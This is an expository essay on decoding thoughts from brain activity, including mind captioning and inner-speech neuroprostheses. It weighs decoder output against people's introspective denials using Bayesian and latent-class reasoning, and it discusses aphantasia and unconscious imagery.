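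Horikawa (2025, *Mind captioning*) decoded descriptions of videos from the brain activity of people who were watching or remembering them. Six native speakers of Japanese each spent about 17 hours in the experiments and watched more than 2,000 short clips. Online workers had written 20 English captions for each clip. A language model turned the captions into features, and Horikawa fitted a linear model to predict those features from brain activity. To turn the decoded features into words, a program starts with a meaningless placeholder. It repeatedly masks or inserts words, has a second language model fill the gaps, and keeps the versions whose features best match the decoded ones. After 100 rounds, the result is usually a readable sentence.

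Horikawa tested whether each description matched the captions of the right clip better than those of 99 others. The descriptions did so about half the time for clips that participants were watching. For clips that participants were recalling with their eyes closed, the rate was nearly 40 percent in the best participants. Guessing would give 1 percent in both cases. These figures come from brain activity averaged over five repetitions, which isn't possible with a passing thought.

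When Horikawa trained the decoder on captions with their words shuffled, the output contained relevant words in an incoherent order. This is good evidence that the second language model did not simply impose sensible word order. It is still unclear how much the method depends on scenes being typical, and Horikawa suggests testing it on scenes such as a man biting a dog.

The sentences are still translations. They are in English, although the participants were native Japanese speakers, and excluding the brain's language areas hardly reduced accuracy. They seldom mention emotions because Horikawa told the caption writers to describe what was visible. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" and denies that it literally reconstructs mental content. Such a decoder could turn Ana's fleeting mental image of her brother holding a phone into a sentence about a phone call, even if no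 such sentence had occurred to her.

### Inner speech that nobody asked for

Most of these experiments decode something that the researchers had presented or requested. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, also looked for words that participants were saying to themselves without being asked to. They worked with four people who could no longer speak intelligibly, three because of the degenerative disease ALS and one because of a stroke. One of them could communicate only by moving his eyes. Surgeons had implanted two to six small arrays, each with 64 electrodes, in each person's motor cortex along the precentral gyrus, which includes areas that control speech.

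The researchers began with seven one-syllable words, so guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time. In one participant, a classifier identified 72.6 percent of the words she imagined saying and 97.9 percent of those she tried to say aloud. Inner speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. The same region also responded to words that participants only heard or read. In another participant, the classifier identified 92.1 percent of the words she heard, so a word decoded from this region may not be one the person is saying to herself.

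Three participants then imagined saying whole sentences, which a decoder turned into text in real time. The researchers measured the error rate as the number of words they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the target sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the three participants' error rates were 14, 24 and 33 percent. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, error rates ranged from 26 to 54 percent. A language model again helped by favoring likely word sequences.

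To test whether they could decode inner speech they had not asked for, the researchers had one participant memorize three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. They expected her to rehearse something like "up, right, up". Before she moved, they could decode each direction better than chance. They could not do so when she memorized only one arrow or copied a drawing made of three lines, so preparing the hand movements does not explain the result. The signal was also stronger when they told her to memorize the arrows verbally rather than visually.

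In the counting task, two participants looked at a grid of 100 colored shapes and counted the 10 to 20 of one kind, such as the green circles. Nobody told the participants to count in words. The decoder could output only numbers, and it had no information about the order in which numbers usually come. Even so, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the trial went on, which did not happen when the researchers ran the same analysis on imagined sentences.

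This is a statistical trend, and the decoder did not capture every number. With the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, it produced an average of 0.45 number words per counting trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other, although each trial had at least ten shapes to count. The averages were lower when the participants imagined sentences, at 0 and 0.09.

Kunz and colleagues also gave participants open-ended prompts, such as thinking of a favorite movie quote. The decoder output more words than when participants were asked to clear their minds, but most of the text was gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish it because of privacy and because they could not tell whether it reflected what the participants had thought.

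The researchers also tested a lock that keeps a speech device from revealing private inner speech. The device outputs nothing until the user imagines saying an unlikely keyword, "chittychittybangbang". In 80 trials with one participant, half of them with the keyword, the system correctly unlocked or stayed locked 79 times. For devices that decode attempted speech, they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data.

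The counting and arrow tasks show that a decoder can pick up words that nobody asked a person to produce, but not that it can pick up words the person does not experience. Goldman (2025), in *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication*, quotes the senior researcher, Frank Willett, who defines inner speech as imagining the sounds of speech, the feeling of speaking, or both. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, similarly write that people often experience it as a faint auditory image of words. One of Kunz's participants imagined his sentences in the voice of a well-known actor, and the woman who memorized the arrows said she could confidently switch between verbal and visual memory. People who count silently can normally say they were counting, and nobody in the study denied it. If Ana had been talking to herself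 about her brother in this way, she would presumably have said yes.

### Whether this is mind reading

Rathkopf and colleagues propose four conditions for neuroscientific mind reading:

1. It discerns mental content.
2. It does so through a prediction about some property of the experimental condition, such as which picture the participant saw.
3. During testing, the prediction does not rely on the participant's intentionally producing conventional symbols, such as words.
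4. The algorithm that makes the prediction takes only neural data as input.

By this standard, telling from a brain scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house is mind reading, and researchers have been doing it since about 2001. The decoder for stories that people listened to and mind captioning also qualify. *BrainLLM* fails the fourth condition when it receives the preceding words of the story, as does *MindAlign* when it receives an image. The imagined sentences in the Stanford study fail the third, because the participants produced words on purpose for the device to decode. The counting task is harder to classify, but I would count it as mind reading. People who count in their heads produce number words intentionally, but not to tell anyone anything, and the third condition is meant to exclude communication.

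Because this standard is so easy to meet, Rathkopf and colleagues add four dimensions for judging such studies. Granularity is how finely a decoder distinguishes contents. Generalizability is how far the test differs from the training. The other two are independence from the stimulus and independence from background knowledge. Rathkopf and colleagues leave out accuracy because it can be compared only within one experimental design.

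| Experiment | Granularity | Generalizability | Independence from the stimulus | Independence from background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories heard, 2023 | High: open-ended text | New stories, imagined stories and silent films | Low: the story sets the content | Low: a language model generates the wording |
| Recalled videos, Horikawa | High: sentences, tested against 100 candidates | New videos, and from watching to remembering | Medium: the screen is dark to closed eyes, but a written cue says what to recall | Medium: a language model fills the gaps, but starts without any text |
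| Silent counting, Kunz and colleagues | Low: number words only | From requested to unrequested inner speech | Medium: the task calls for counting, but not for inner speech | Medium: no help with the order, but the researchers knew to look for numbers |

Ana's case would rank very high for independence from the stimulus, since nothing in the experiment had to do with her brother. That also makes the second condition hard to meet, because the experiment has no property for the decoder to predict. Rathkopf and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they have no general solution. They imagine a participant who is free to think about anything and thinks about an essay she is writing on an obscure seventeenth-century painter. They say it would be shockingly impressive if a decoder produced the painter's name.

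The decoded sentence "I should call my brother" would be much less impressive. Plenty of people have a brother they ought to call, so the sentence could be true of Ana's life even if the decoder had extracted almost nothing from her brain. Rathkopf and colleagues compare this reliance on background knowledge to a psychic's trick of asking "Who is X?", where X is a common name in the area.

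## How to test a decoder when the person's report is the only standard

For thoughts that nobody prompted, researchers can check a decoder's answers only against the person's own reports. If they treat those reports as ground truth, they will count every disagreement as the decoder's error. Such a test can show that the decoder usually matches what people say about their thoughts, but not that it is ever right when the person is wrong.

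Scoring a decoder against people's reports can make a good decoder look bad. In an invented example, researchers question people on 10,000 occasions, and a certain kind of thought is present on 1,000 of them. People acknowledge 400 of these thoughts and deny 600. On the other 9,000 occasions, they wrongly report such a thought 180 times. Judged by these reports, a perfect decoder would seem to miss 180 of the 580 reported thoughts and raise 600 false alarms. If engineers adjusted it to match the reports more closely, it would become worse at detecting thoughts.

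Medical statisticians have the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect one. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests for an infection, one of which detected only about 65 percent of infections. When they treated that test as perfect, they underestimated by 10 percent or more how often the other tests correctly came back negative for uninfected people.

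The problem of calibration, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman called it, is to find out when introspection succeeds and about which mental states. *Calibrating Introspection* (Spener, 2015) points out that every source of knowledge faces such a problem, but that introspection seems worse off because nobody else can look into the same mind to check. Goldman doubted that a brain measurement could help. It could validate people's reports only if it were an accurate measure of consciousness, and he saw no way to establish that without relying on reports.

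### How thermometers came to correct the sense of heat

Thermoscopes showed that something was getting warmer but had no numerical scale. The first people to build them could check them only against their own sensations of hot and cold, yet we now trust thermometers over those sensations. In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel uses this history to argue that scientists can calibrate an instrument against a standard they know to be faulty.

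Sensations of heat were unreliable, but nobody had reason to doubt them in most ordinary cases. Agreeing with them in those cases gave a thermoscope some credibility, and it did better where they failed. For example, if you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. Water in a bucket has one temperature at a time, which Michel calls the principle of single value, so at least one of the sensations is wrong. A thermoscope gives a single reading for the same water.

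Michel thinks that research on perception can proceed in the same way. In a typical experiment, a shape flashes on a screen, and the participant says whether it was a square or a diamond and then whether she saw it or guessed. The experimenter can check her answer about the shape against what was on the screen and, from many such answers, calculate d′, a measure of how well she tells the stimuli apart. Michel relies on two modest principles: the better people perceive something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, and people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. These principles agree in most cases but conflict in blindsight, where patients guess well yet deny seeing anything. Michel takes this conflict as a reason to distrust d′ there.

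So the patients' denials are accepted, but anyone who trusts Ana's decoder must reject hers. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, argues that the thermoscope story does not show how we could come to reject such a denial. In the bucket, one sensation contradicts another, so we would know something was wrong even without an instrument. Neither blindsight patients nor Ana contradict themselves. The principle of single value doesn't help either, since experiences may really differ between people and between moments.

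Mckilliam also describes a worry about which evidence should take priority. We may think that good performance indicates consciousness only because we have noticed the connection through introspection. If so, it is unclear how a measure based on performance could correct introspection. Even if the two kinds of evidence were independent, choosing between them might be arbitrary. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and you have no other evidence, you should not side with either.

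His solution is to look for the best explanation of all the evidence. Suppose you test two buckets, one after the other. The second feels much warmer, but the thermometer gives the same reading for both. Thermometers and touch agree so often that both must respond to a common cause. If you can find nothing wrong with the thermometer this time, the best explanation is that your sense of touch was wrong, even though your sensations are consistent and the buckets could well differ in temperature. Researchers could likewise start from people's reports, find the behavior and brain processes that regularly go with them, infer a common mechanism, and use evidence of that mechanism when a report disagrees. Rorty used similar reasoning to justify trusting the encephalograph over Jones.

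This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but denials are still hard to interpret. Mckilliam's example is people who say they have no mental images. If one of them shows all the physiological signs of imagery, she may have overlooked an experience, or the signs may come from imagery she isn't conscious of. Mckilliam suggests looking for further differences in cognition and the brain that would distinguish people with unconscious imagery from everyone else.

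Ana's case is harder in practice. Nobody can calculate a d′ for her thoughts, because there was no shape on a screen, and she has given only one answer. Michel explains that researchers combine many trials, and usually many people, so that slips and momentary lapses cancel out. As a result, they can't say whether a person was conscious of any single stimulus. At best, they could give Ana an error rate for people like her in similar situations.

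### How often people are wrong about their own minds

It is hard to keep distrusting all introspection, because people rely on it in everyday tasks. In Spener's examples, a birdwatcher focuses her binoculars by judging whether things look blurred to her, someone ordering a pizza judges how hungry he feels, and a person with too many errands notices that she is thinking hastily and makes herself slow down. Spener argues that we can reasonably count such judgments as knowledge when doing so helps explain what people are able to do.

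The third example is the closest to Ana's case because it concerns thinking. But a person can notice that their thoughts are rushed without noticing each one. If Ana regularly missed passing thoughts about her brother, it is hard to name anything this would stop her from doing. Spener's argument therefore gives her denial little support, although it doesn't count against it.

Some kinds of error are well understood. When people are unsure whether they saw something, they tend to say they did not. Michel adds that people often try to keep their false alarms rare, which makes them more cautious as the stimulus gets harder to detect. If this is also true of faint thoughts, people will deny many of them. People also use words differently, and what one person calls a brief glimpse another may call no experience at all. Mckilliam also expects more mistakes about things outside the focus of attention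 and about experiences that have just ended, and a stray thought in a noisy scanner could be both.

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a person is being cautious or is unaware of what she saw. Fleming and Dolan (2010), whose experiment Michel describes, asked people to judge whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word and then to bet either £5 or 50 pence that they were right. A low bet might mean that the person had not consciously seen the letters, or only that she hated to lose money. The experimenters calculated how an ideal bettor and a strongly loss-averse bettor would each behave. The participants' bets closely matched those of the loss-averse bettor, so a low bet was poor evidence that someone had seen nothing. However, this method works only when the experimenters know the correct answer. If Ana bet that she had not been thinking of her brother, they could not tell whether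 she was right.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a prominent critic of introspection, calls it "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti", because memory, expectation, inference and much else influence what people say about their minds. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that introspection may be too complicated to model. Michel replies that researchers need to model only the errors that persist when they average over many trials. In *Introspective Insecurity*, Bayne (2015) also finds Schwitzgebel's case weaker than it looks, but accepts that some experiences seem harder to introspect than others. None of these arguments includes an estimate of how often people deny thoughts they have just had.

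### Weighing the decoder against the denial

Even without that figure, Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it. Suppose that Ana has the relevant kind of thought on 10 percent of occasions. The decoder outputs it on 80 percent of the occasions when she has it and on 10 percent of those when she does not. She denies the thought 10 percent of the time when it is present and 98 percent of the time when it is absent. If T is the thought, D the decoder's positive output and N her "no", then

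P(T | D, N) = (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.08.

Out of 10,000 occasions, Ana has the thought on 1,000. The decoder detects it on 800 of these, and Ana denies 80 of those 800. On the 9,000 occasions without the thought, the decoder produces 900 false positives, and she correctly denies 882 of them. So when the decoder outputs the thought and Ana denies it, she is right 882 times out of 962. From the decoder's output alone, the probability that she was having the thought was 0.47.

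The result changes greatly if she misses more of her thoughts or if the decoder makes fewer mistakes:

| Share of her thoughts that she denies | Decoder's false-positive rate | Probability that she had the thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.08 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.31 |
| 60% | 2% | 0.73 |

With the figures in the last row, it would be reasonable to believe the decoder over Ana. The same circularity appears if we treat reports as ground truth, because that means entering zero in the first column, which makes the probability zero however good the decoder is.

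The starting probability of 10 percent is also high for one particular sentence at one particular moment. If it were 0.1 percent, the result in the last row would be about 0.02. A decoder that can output any sentence should seldom output this one by mistake, which would raise the result, but its language model may be biased toward sentences about calling relatives. Researchers would have to measure the false-positive rate for that kind of sentence.

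The calculation also assumes that the decoder's errors and Ana's are independent, meaning that once we know whether the thought is present, her answer doesn't help predict the decoder's output. This could easily be false. In the first row, Ana acknowledges 900 of her 1,000 thoughts. A decoder that detected 800 of those 900, and none of the 100 she denies, would still have a hit rate of 80 percent, but every positive output she denied would be a false alarm. A decoder might well behave like this if all its training examples were thoughts that people had acknowledged.

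### Estimating errors without a standard

Statisticians can use latent-class analysis when no test is perfect. It assumes that every case belongs to one of two hidden classes, such as infected and uninfected, and uses the pattern of agreement among several tests to estimate how common each class is and how often each test is wrong.

Ana's experimenters could use three yes/no indicators: the decoder's output, her report, and whether she then recognizes the word "brother" unusually fast when it flashes on a screen. (The recognition test is only an illustration that nobody has validated for this purpose.) Three indicators can give eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of the patterns add up to one, so they provide seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns, namely how often the hidden state is present and how often each indicator is positive when the state is present and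 when it is absent. Two indicators would not be enough because, as *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* shows, they provide three equations for five unknowns.

Write π for how often the state is present, aᵢ for the probability that indicator i is positive when it is present, and bᵢ for the probability that it is positive when it is absent. If the errors are independent within each class, the pattern "decoder yes, report no, recognition yes" has the probability

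π a₁(1 − a₂)a₃ + (1 − π) b₁(1 − b₂)b₃.

The other seven patterns have similar formulas. Researchers observe how often each pattern occurs and solve for the unknowns.

Agreement alone can reveal which indicators are wrong, because indicators with independent errors vary together only through their response to the hidden state. The covariance of the decoder and the report, which measures how far they vary together, is π(1 − π)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂). Multiplying this by the covariance of the decoder and recognition, then dividing by the covariance of the report and recognition, cancels everything specific to the report and recognition. The result, π(1 − π)(a₁ − b₁)², depends only on how common the state is (π) and how well the decoder distinguishes its presence from its absence (a₁ − b₁). The rate at which all three indicators are positive together provides the remaining information needed to separate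 these two quantities.

This would be an advance because researchers could then estimate the share of thoughts that Ana denies. A third indicator could also change the conclusion about a single occasion. In the second row of the table, the probability is 0.35. If fast recognition occurs on 70 percent of the occasions when the thought is present and 20 percent when it is absent, the probability rises to about 0.66 when Ana denies the thought but recognizes "brother" fast.

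All of this assumes that the indicators' errors are independent, and shared causes of error violate that assumption. Keddie and colleagues give the example of a severe infection, which many different tests will detect, whereas all of them may miss a mild one. A strong thought could likewise be easier to decode, easier to report and more likely to speed recognition. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* defends the assumption by arguing that its three tests detect different targets. That helps against errors from a shared biological mechanism, but not against differences in severity. Ana's indicators might not even detect different targets if researchers had trained the decoder on her reports.

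The problem may not show up in the data. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which gave correlated results in infected people. Analyses that assumed independence usually overestimated how well the correlated tests detected infection, with a median overestimate of about 9 percentage points and some of nearly 40. The standard checks flagged the correlated pair in only 10 to 12 percent of the simulations and wrongly flagged the two uncorrelated tests in 50 to 65 percent. With three tests, finding the seven unknowns uses all seven equations, leaving none to check the model.

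If the model fits, the researchers have found a hidden class that explains the agreement, but they still don't know what it is. *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis* explains that medical researchers assume the two classes are people with and without the disease. The equations don't determine which class is which, because swapping them gives an equally good solution. Researchers therefore add the condition that a positive result is more likely when the disease is present. In Ana's case, the class might be occasions when she is thinking that she should call her brother, but it could equally be occasions when the concept *brother* is active for some other reason, such as a remark she overheard on the way to the scanner.

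### What a denial is evidence of

Neuroscientists also use denials to find out which brain activity produces experience. When colors flicker very fast, activity in the primary visual cortex, or V1, follows the flicker, but people report seeing a single steady color. Many researchers take such mismatches as evidence that V1 is not part of the neural basis of visual experience. Kozuch, in *The received method for ruling out brain areas from being NCC*, argues that this reasoning undermines itself. (NCC stands for neural correlates of consciousness.) His argument runs as follows:

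1. If people consistently deny experiencing what a brain area represents, the best explanation is that the area's content is inaccessible to them.
2. If the content is inaccessible, they would deny it whether or not they experienced it.
3. Their denials are therefore no evidence that they do not experience it.

A person is equally likely to deny an experience whether or not they had it, so the denial doesn't change the probability that they did. Further denials only strengthen the case that the content is inaccessible to them.

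The argument works only if experience without access is possible, as Block believes it is. Some evidence comes from experiments in which participants briefly see an array of letters. They say they saw all the letters but can name only a few. If a signal after the array disappears indicates which row to report, they can name most of that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that they experienced more than they could access. Others think the participants are mistaken about how much they saw. Ana's case differs from theirs because she claims less experience than the decoder indicates, while they claim more than they can describe.

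A closer parallel is hemispatial neglect, in which patients with damage to the right side of the brain ignore things on their left. A patient shown drawings of two houses may not notice that the left half of one is on fire, yet say she would rather live in the other. Information about the fire has evidently affected her choice. The two sides dispute whether she experienced the flames but could not access the experience, or never experienced them.

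Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett, who are among the opponents Kozuch lists, imagine a patient who insists that an apple looks grey to him while scientists tell him that he is conscious of red, because they have detected the right kind of activity in his visual cortex. Cohen and Dennett argue that if a person cannot report a state, remember it or act on it, even when asked directly, then somebody needs to explain what makes it an experience and not just unconscious processing. They do not claim that people are always right about their experience.

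Kozuch's reply concerns accessibility, which means only that a state could be accessed, not that it is. Suppose that someone has an experience for a few seconds and never accesses it. Halfway through, a surgeon cuts the connections that would have carried it to the systems for reporting. Those connections were idle, and activity in the brain area they lead from continues unchanged. If experience requires accessibility, the experience stops when the surgeon cuts them. Kozuch finds this hard to believe but admits that it doesn't refute the other side. Someone who thinks that experience depends on how a state is connected to the rest of the brain can accept the result.

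One objection is that, by Kozuch's reasoning, we could not rule out experience in the spinal cord, whose activity nobody can report either. Kozuch answers that there is no positive evidence of experience in the spinal cord, whereas V1 is part of the cerebral cortex, some parts of which do produce experience. That is a reason to leave the question about V1 open, but only a weak reason to think that V1 produces experience.

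Ana's denial is better evidence than the denials in Kozuch's argument. People consistently fail to report what V1 represents in these experiments, but Ana can presumably report a thought about her brother on another day. Access to thoughts like this one usually works, so her "no" is some evidence that she did not feel the thought. Its strength depends on how often access fails for thoughts that people do feel, and nobody can measure that from reports alone.

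Kozuch borrows an alternative from Block. Researchers would look for a property of neural activity that comes and goes with reported experience in areas that people can access, and then look for it in areas that they cannot. The property might turn out to be a mark of access rather than experience. Kozuch hopes that further research will find two distinct kinds of activity, one more closely tied to reporting, and that the other will be the mark of experience. That would also begin to answer Cohen and Dennett. If researchers found this mark in the activity that the decoder translated from Ana's recording, they would have a reason to say that she felt the thought she denies.

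## People who report no mental images although their brains carry the content

People with aphantasia report that they form only faint mental images or none at all. A woman with no imagery can describe a rising sun, but when she is asked to picture one, she sees nothing in her mind's eye. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, put the prevalence of aphantasia at 3 to 5 percent. Most of these people report faint images, and about 0.7 percent of the population report none. Researchers usually identify aphantasia with a questionnaire in which people rate sixteen details of imagined scenes from 1 ("no image at all") to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). A total of 16 means no image on any item, and many studies count everyone up to about 32 as aphantasic.

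People who report no mental images are a close real-life counterpart to Ana's case, and are easier to study in some ways. An experimenter can tell the participant which pattern to imagine, so the label for her brain activity doesn't depend on her report. The participant can also report having no image on many attempts, which lets researchers average over trials.

The participant knows what she was told to imagine. She denies having an image of red stripes, but she doesn't deny thinking about them, so if anything goes unfelt here, it is the image and not the topic.

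### Decoding an attempt to imagine

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, compared 14 people with aphantasia and 18 people with typical imagery. Dolan (2025) reports in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* that the researchers first checked the participants' questionnaire answers with a binocular rivalry test. In this test, each eye views a different pattern, and people tend to see one pattern at a time. Most people are more likely to first see the one they have just imagined, but the participants with aphantasia showed little or no such effect.

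In the scanner, participants either looked at colored patches of stripes or tried to imagine them. A visual cue showed which patch to imagine and where on the screen to imagine it. After each attempt, they rated how vivid the image was from 1 to 4, and the aphantasic participants' ratings averaged about 1.

A classifier could use activity in V1, the primary visual cortex, to identify which pattern a person was trying to imagine, and it did so equally well for people with typical imagery and people with aphantasia, who report no mental images. But the activity differed between the groups. Each side of V1 normally handles the opposite half of the visual field. When people with typical imagery imagined a pattern on the left, the response was stronger on the right side of the brain. In aphantasic participants, it was stronger on the same side as the imagined pattern.

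Chang and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on one task would work on the other, which is called cross-decoding. In people with typical imagery, a classifier trained on imagined patterns could identify patterns they saw, and vice versa. In aphantasic participants, cross-decoding failed in both directions.

An example with invented numbers shows how a pattern can be decoded but not cross-decoded. As before, each scan consists of two numbers, one from each recording site.

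| | Red stripes | Green stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing them | (8, 3) | (3, 8) |
| Imagining them, typical imagery | (6, 4) | (4, 6) |
| Trying to imagine them, aphantasia | (7, 5) | (4, 2) |

A classifier trained on seeing outputs "red" whenever the first number is higher than the second. This works for typical imagery, but in aphantasia the first number is higher for both colors, so the classifier always outputs "red" and is right half the time. A classifier trained on attempts to imagine the colors would easily distinguish (7, 5) from (4, 2).

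Joel Pearson, a member of the team, thinks that aphantasic people have a kind of mental image that is too weak or distorted to become conscious. In Matson (2025), *Mind blindness decoded*, he compares their brains to a computer that does the calculation but doesn't show the result on a screen. But in the team's data, aphantasic participants also had stronger activity in regions associated with language and hearing during their attempts, so they may have been thinking about the patterns in words.

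The groups were small, and the researchers did not track eye movements, so glances toward the cued location could have affected the signals. Aphantasic participants also had weaker V1 responses to patterns they actually saw, which might have made cross-decoding harder. The failure to find a shared pattern in 14 people is therefore less certain than the finding that their attempts could be decoded.

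### Different words or poor introspection

People with aphantasia do well at tasks that seem to require mental images, which puzzled psychologists long before anyone could decode a brain scan. In one such task, mental rotation, a person judges whether two drawings show the same object turned to different angles. Most people report turning the object in their minds, and they take longer when it has further to turn. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) describes experiments in which aphantasic people showed the same pattern of accuracy and response times, although those who scored 16 on the questionnaire were slower.

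People who report no mental images may have ordinary images and describe them unusually. This could easily happen on the questionnaire, since nobody can look at another person's images to learn what "vague and dim" should mean. Rorty's Jones had the same problem with the word "pain". Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, replies that he has a good "mind's ear" and would report fairly vivid auditory images, but finds nothing similar when he tries to picture something. It would be odd if he understood the word "image" for sounds but not for sights.

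This is a good reply for people like Phillips, but about a quarter of aphantasic people report no imagery in any sense, so they have nothing to compare.

Aphantasic people might instead feel images without noticing them. Michel, Morales and colleagues, in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, think this is unlikely because aphantasic people are otherwise cogent and many lack only visual images. A general weakness in introspection should affect imagined sounds too.

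Evidence from the body counts against the explanations that aphantasic people have ordinary images but describe them oddly or overlook them. When most people imagine a bright light, their pupils shrink, and when they read a frightening story, they sweat slightly more. Phillips reports that aphantasic people as a group show neither response, although frightening pictures do make them sweat. If they had ordinary images, their pupils and skin should respond as other people's do.

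Some people do seem to underreport, though. When Adam Zeman and colleagues asked people with the lowest possible questionnaire score about brief flashes of imagery, 30 percent said they had them and nearly 10 percent were unsure. In *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025) therefore warn that people may leave an image unreported because they are cautious about what to call an image, not because the image is unconscious.

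### Images that nobody feels

People with aphantasia may have mental images even if they are right that they don't experience any. In *Unconscious mental imagery*, Nanay argues that imagery can be unconscious and that some people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery. Blomkvist's *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* explains that Nanay defines mental imagery as any perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger, whether or not the person experiences it.

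Michel and colleagues consider this view clearly better than its rivals. Besides mental rotation, they cite a memory experiment by Weber and colleagues (2024), *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*. People with strong or weak imagery looked at a pattern and had to remember it briefly after it disappeared. During the delay, the researchers could reconstruct the pattern from early visual areas equally accurately in both groups. The information they could decode also closely tracked how precisely people remembered the pattern, even in people with complete aphantasia.

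That last result is stronger evidence than decoding alone because it suggests that the person may be using the brain activity. Michel and colleagues conclude that aphantasic people have "blank access", meaning that information from an image is available to them for rational decisions, but they do not experience the image.

The main alternative is that aphantasic people have no images at all and solve the tasks in other ways, such as by remembering a tilt as "two o'clock". There is evidence that some do. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines better than slanted ones, but Rebecca Keogh and colleagues found no such difference in aphantasic participants, who also said they relied less on imagining the pattern. A man known as MX, who lost his imagery later in life, did worse on a visual-spatial task when he had to keep repeating the word "the", but not when he had to tap a pattern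 with his hand. People normally show the reverse, which suggests that MX was using words.

Verbal strategies explain some results, but probably not all of them. Knight and colleagues showed participants a tilted pattern for a quarter of a second and then covered it with another, to leave no time for describing it in words. Participants reported the tilt nine seconds later, and on half of the trials they also had to memorize a sequence of dots in between. Phillips reports that people with no imagery at all did as well as everyone else. MX also had the usual electrical sign of mental rotation in his brain when he judged rotated letters.

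### Whether the decoded state is an image

Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, object that Chang and colleagues did not find unconscious imagery, because the activity lacked the perception-like pattern usually associated with imagery. Monzel and colleagues list the conditions that a neural representation should meet to count as an unconscious visual image:

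- It occurs in the visual system.
- It is specific to what the person is imagining, so that an apple produces a different pattern from a banana.
- It resembles the pattern that occurs when the person sees the thing.

The activity in Chang's aphantasic participants meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

Blomkvist explains that it matters whether this activity counts as an image, because unconscious imagery was supposed to explain how aphantasic people solve visual tasks. An image could explain this because it preserves what the person saw in a picture-like form. If cross-decoding fails, either the content of the activity does not correspond to what people see or its format is different. Chang's team favors a difference in format and suggests that the representation is warped or shifted. But a representation with a different content or format might not explain how aphantasic people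 solve the tasks, which was the reason for positing an image. Blomkvist concludes that the question is still open.

Activity in the visual cortex is not necessarily visual, either. Researchers can use activity in early visual areas to tell which kind of sound a blindfolded person is hearing or imagining. In *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* (2024), Cabbai and colleagues played evocative sounds to blindfolded participants. When aphantasic participants simply listened, the researchers could decode the sounds from V1, although the participants reported no images. When these participants tried to imagine what they heard, decoding fell to chance.

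Cabbai and colleagues could not decode voluntary attempts to imagine, whereas Chang and colleagues could. Horikawa (2025) presented *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics* at the Vision Sciences Society meeting. He trained decoders on brain activity while aphantasic people looked at pictures of objects, then used them on the same people's attempts to imagine objects. The decoders identified the category of the imagined object better than chance, and nearly as well as in people with typical imagery. Chang and colleagues did not find this transfer from seeing to imagining.

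Both studies may be right, because Horikawa used objects instead of stripes and drew on visual areas beyond V1. Some higher visual areas are active even when a person merely recalls facts about an object, such as its color, so transfer there might reflect knowledge and not a picture. However, Horikawa found a match for several levels of visual features, which is harder to explain by factual knowledge alone. If others confirm this result, the objection from Scholz and colleagues will no longer hold for imagined objects. Horikawa concludes only that brain activity can carry visual content without visual awareness, and that decoding is therefore poor evidence of consciousness.

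Hong and Yoon (2026) scanned four people, three of them aphantasic, and presented the results in *Aphantasia* at a later meeting of the same society. They could decode the direction of stripes that participants saw, remembered or imagined. In the memory task, participants saw two sets of stripes on every trial and only then learned which one to remember, so a lingering response to the stimulus is unlikely to explain the result. The imagery task is less convincing because an arrow showed participants which direction to imagine, and the decoder might have picked up the arrow. Hong and Yoon call the imagined patterns "sensory-like", but decoding each task separately cannot establish this, as the example with red and green stripes shows.

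### The comparison with blindsight

Michel and colleagues suggest that aphantasia resembles blindsight, and that this explains why aphantasic people give fewer details when describing past events. Someone who is unaware of having information will not volunteer it, though a multiple-choice test might reveal it. They also propose testing whether aphantasic people, like blindsight patients, are better at choosing between two options than at saying whether something was there.

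*Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight* (Bartolomeo and Arcangeli, 2026) argues that the analogy between aphantasia and blindsight fails. Blindsight patients usually do only slightly better than chance and feel that they are guessing, while aphantasic people often do as well as anyone else and report that they just know the answer. An aphantasic cook can say that spinach is darker than lettuce and use this to choose a garnish, whereas a blindsight patient would not spontaneously act on the tilt of a line in his blind field.

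This objection to the comparison is fair, but it does not refute blank access. An aphantasic person who just knows is more like the imaginary person with superblindsight described by Block, one of Michel's coauthors, than like a real blindsight patient. It is still hard to call aphantasia a real example of superblindsight. The cook has access to an answer, but she may have got it from an unfelt image or may just remember that spinach is dark.

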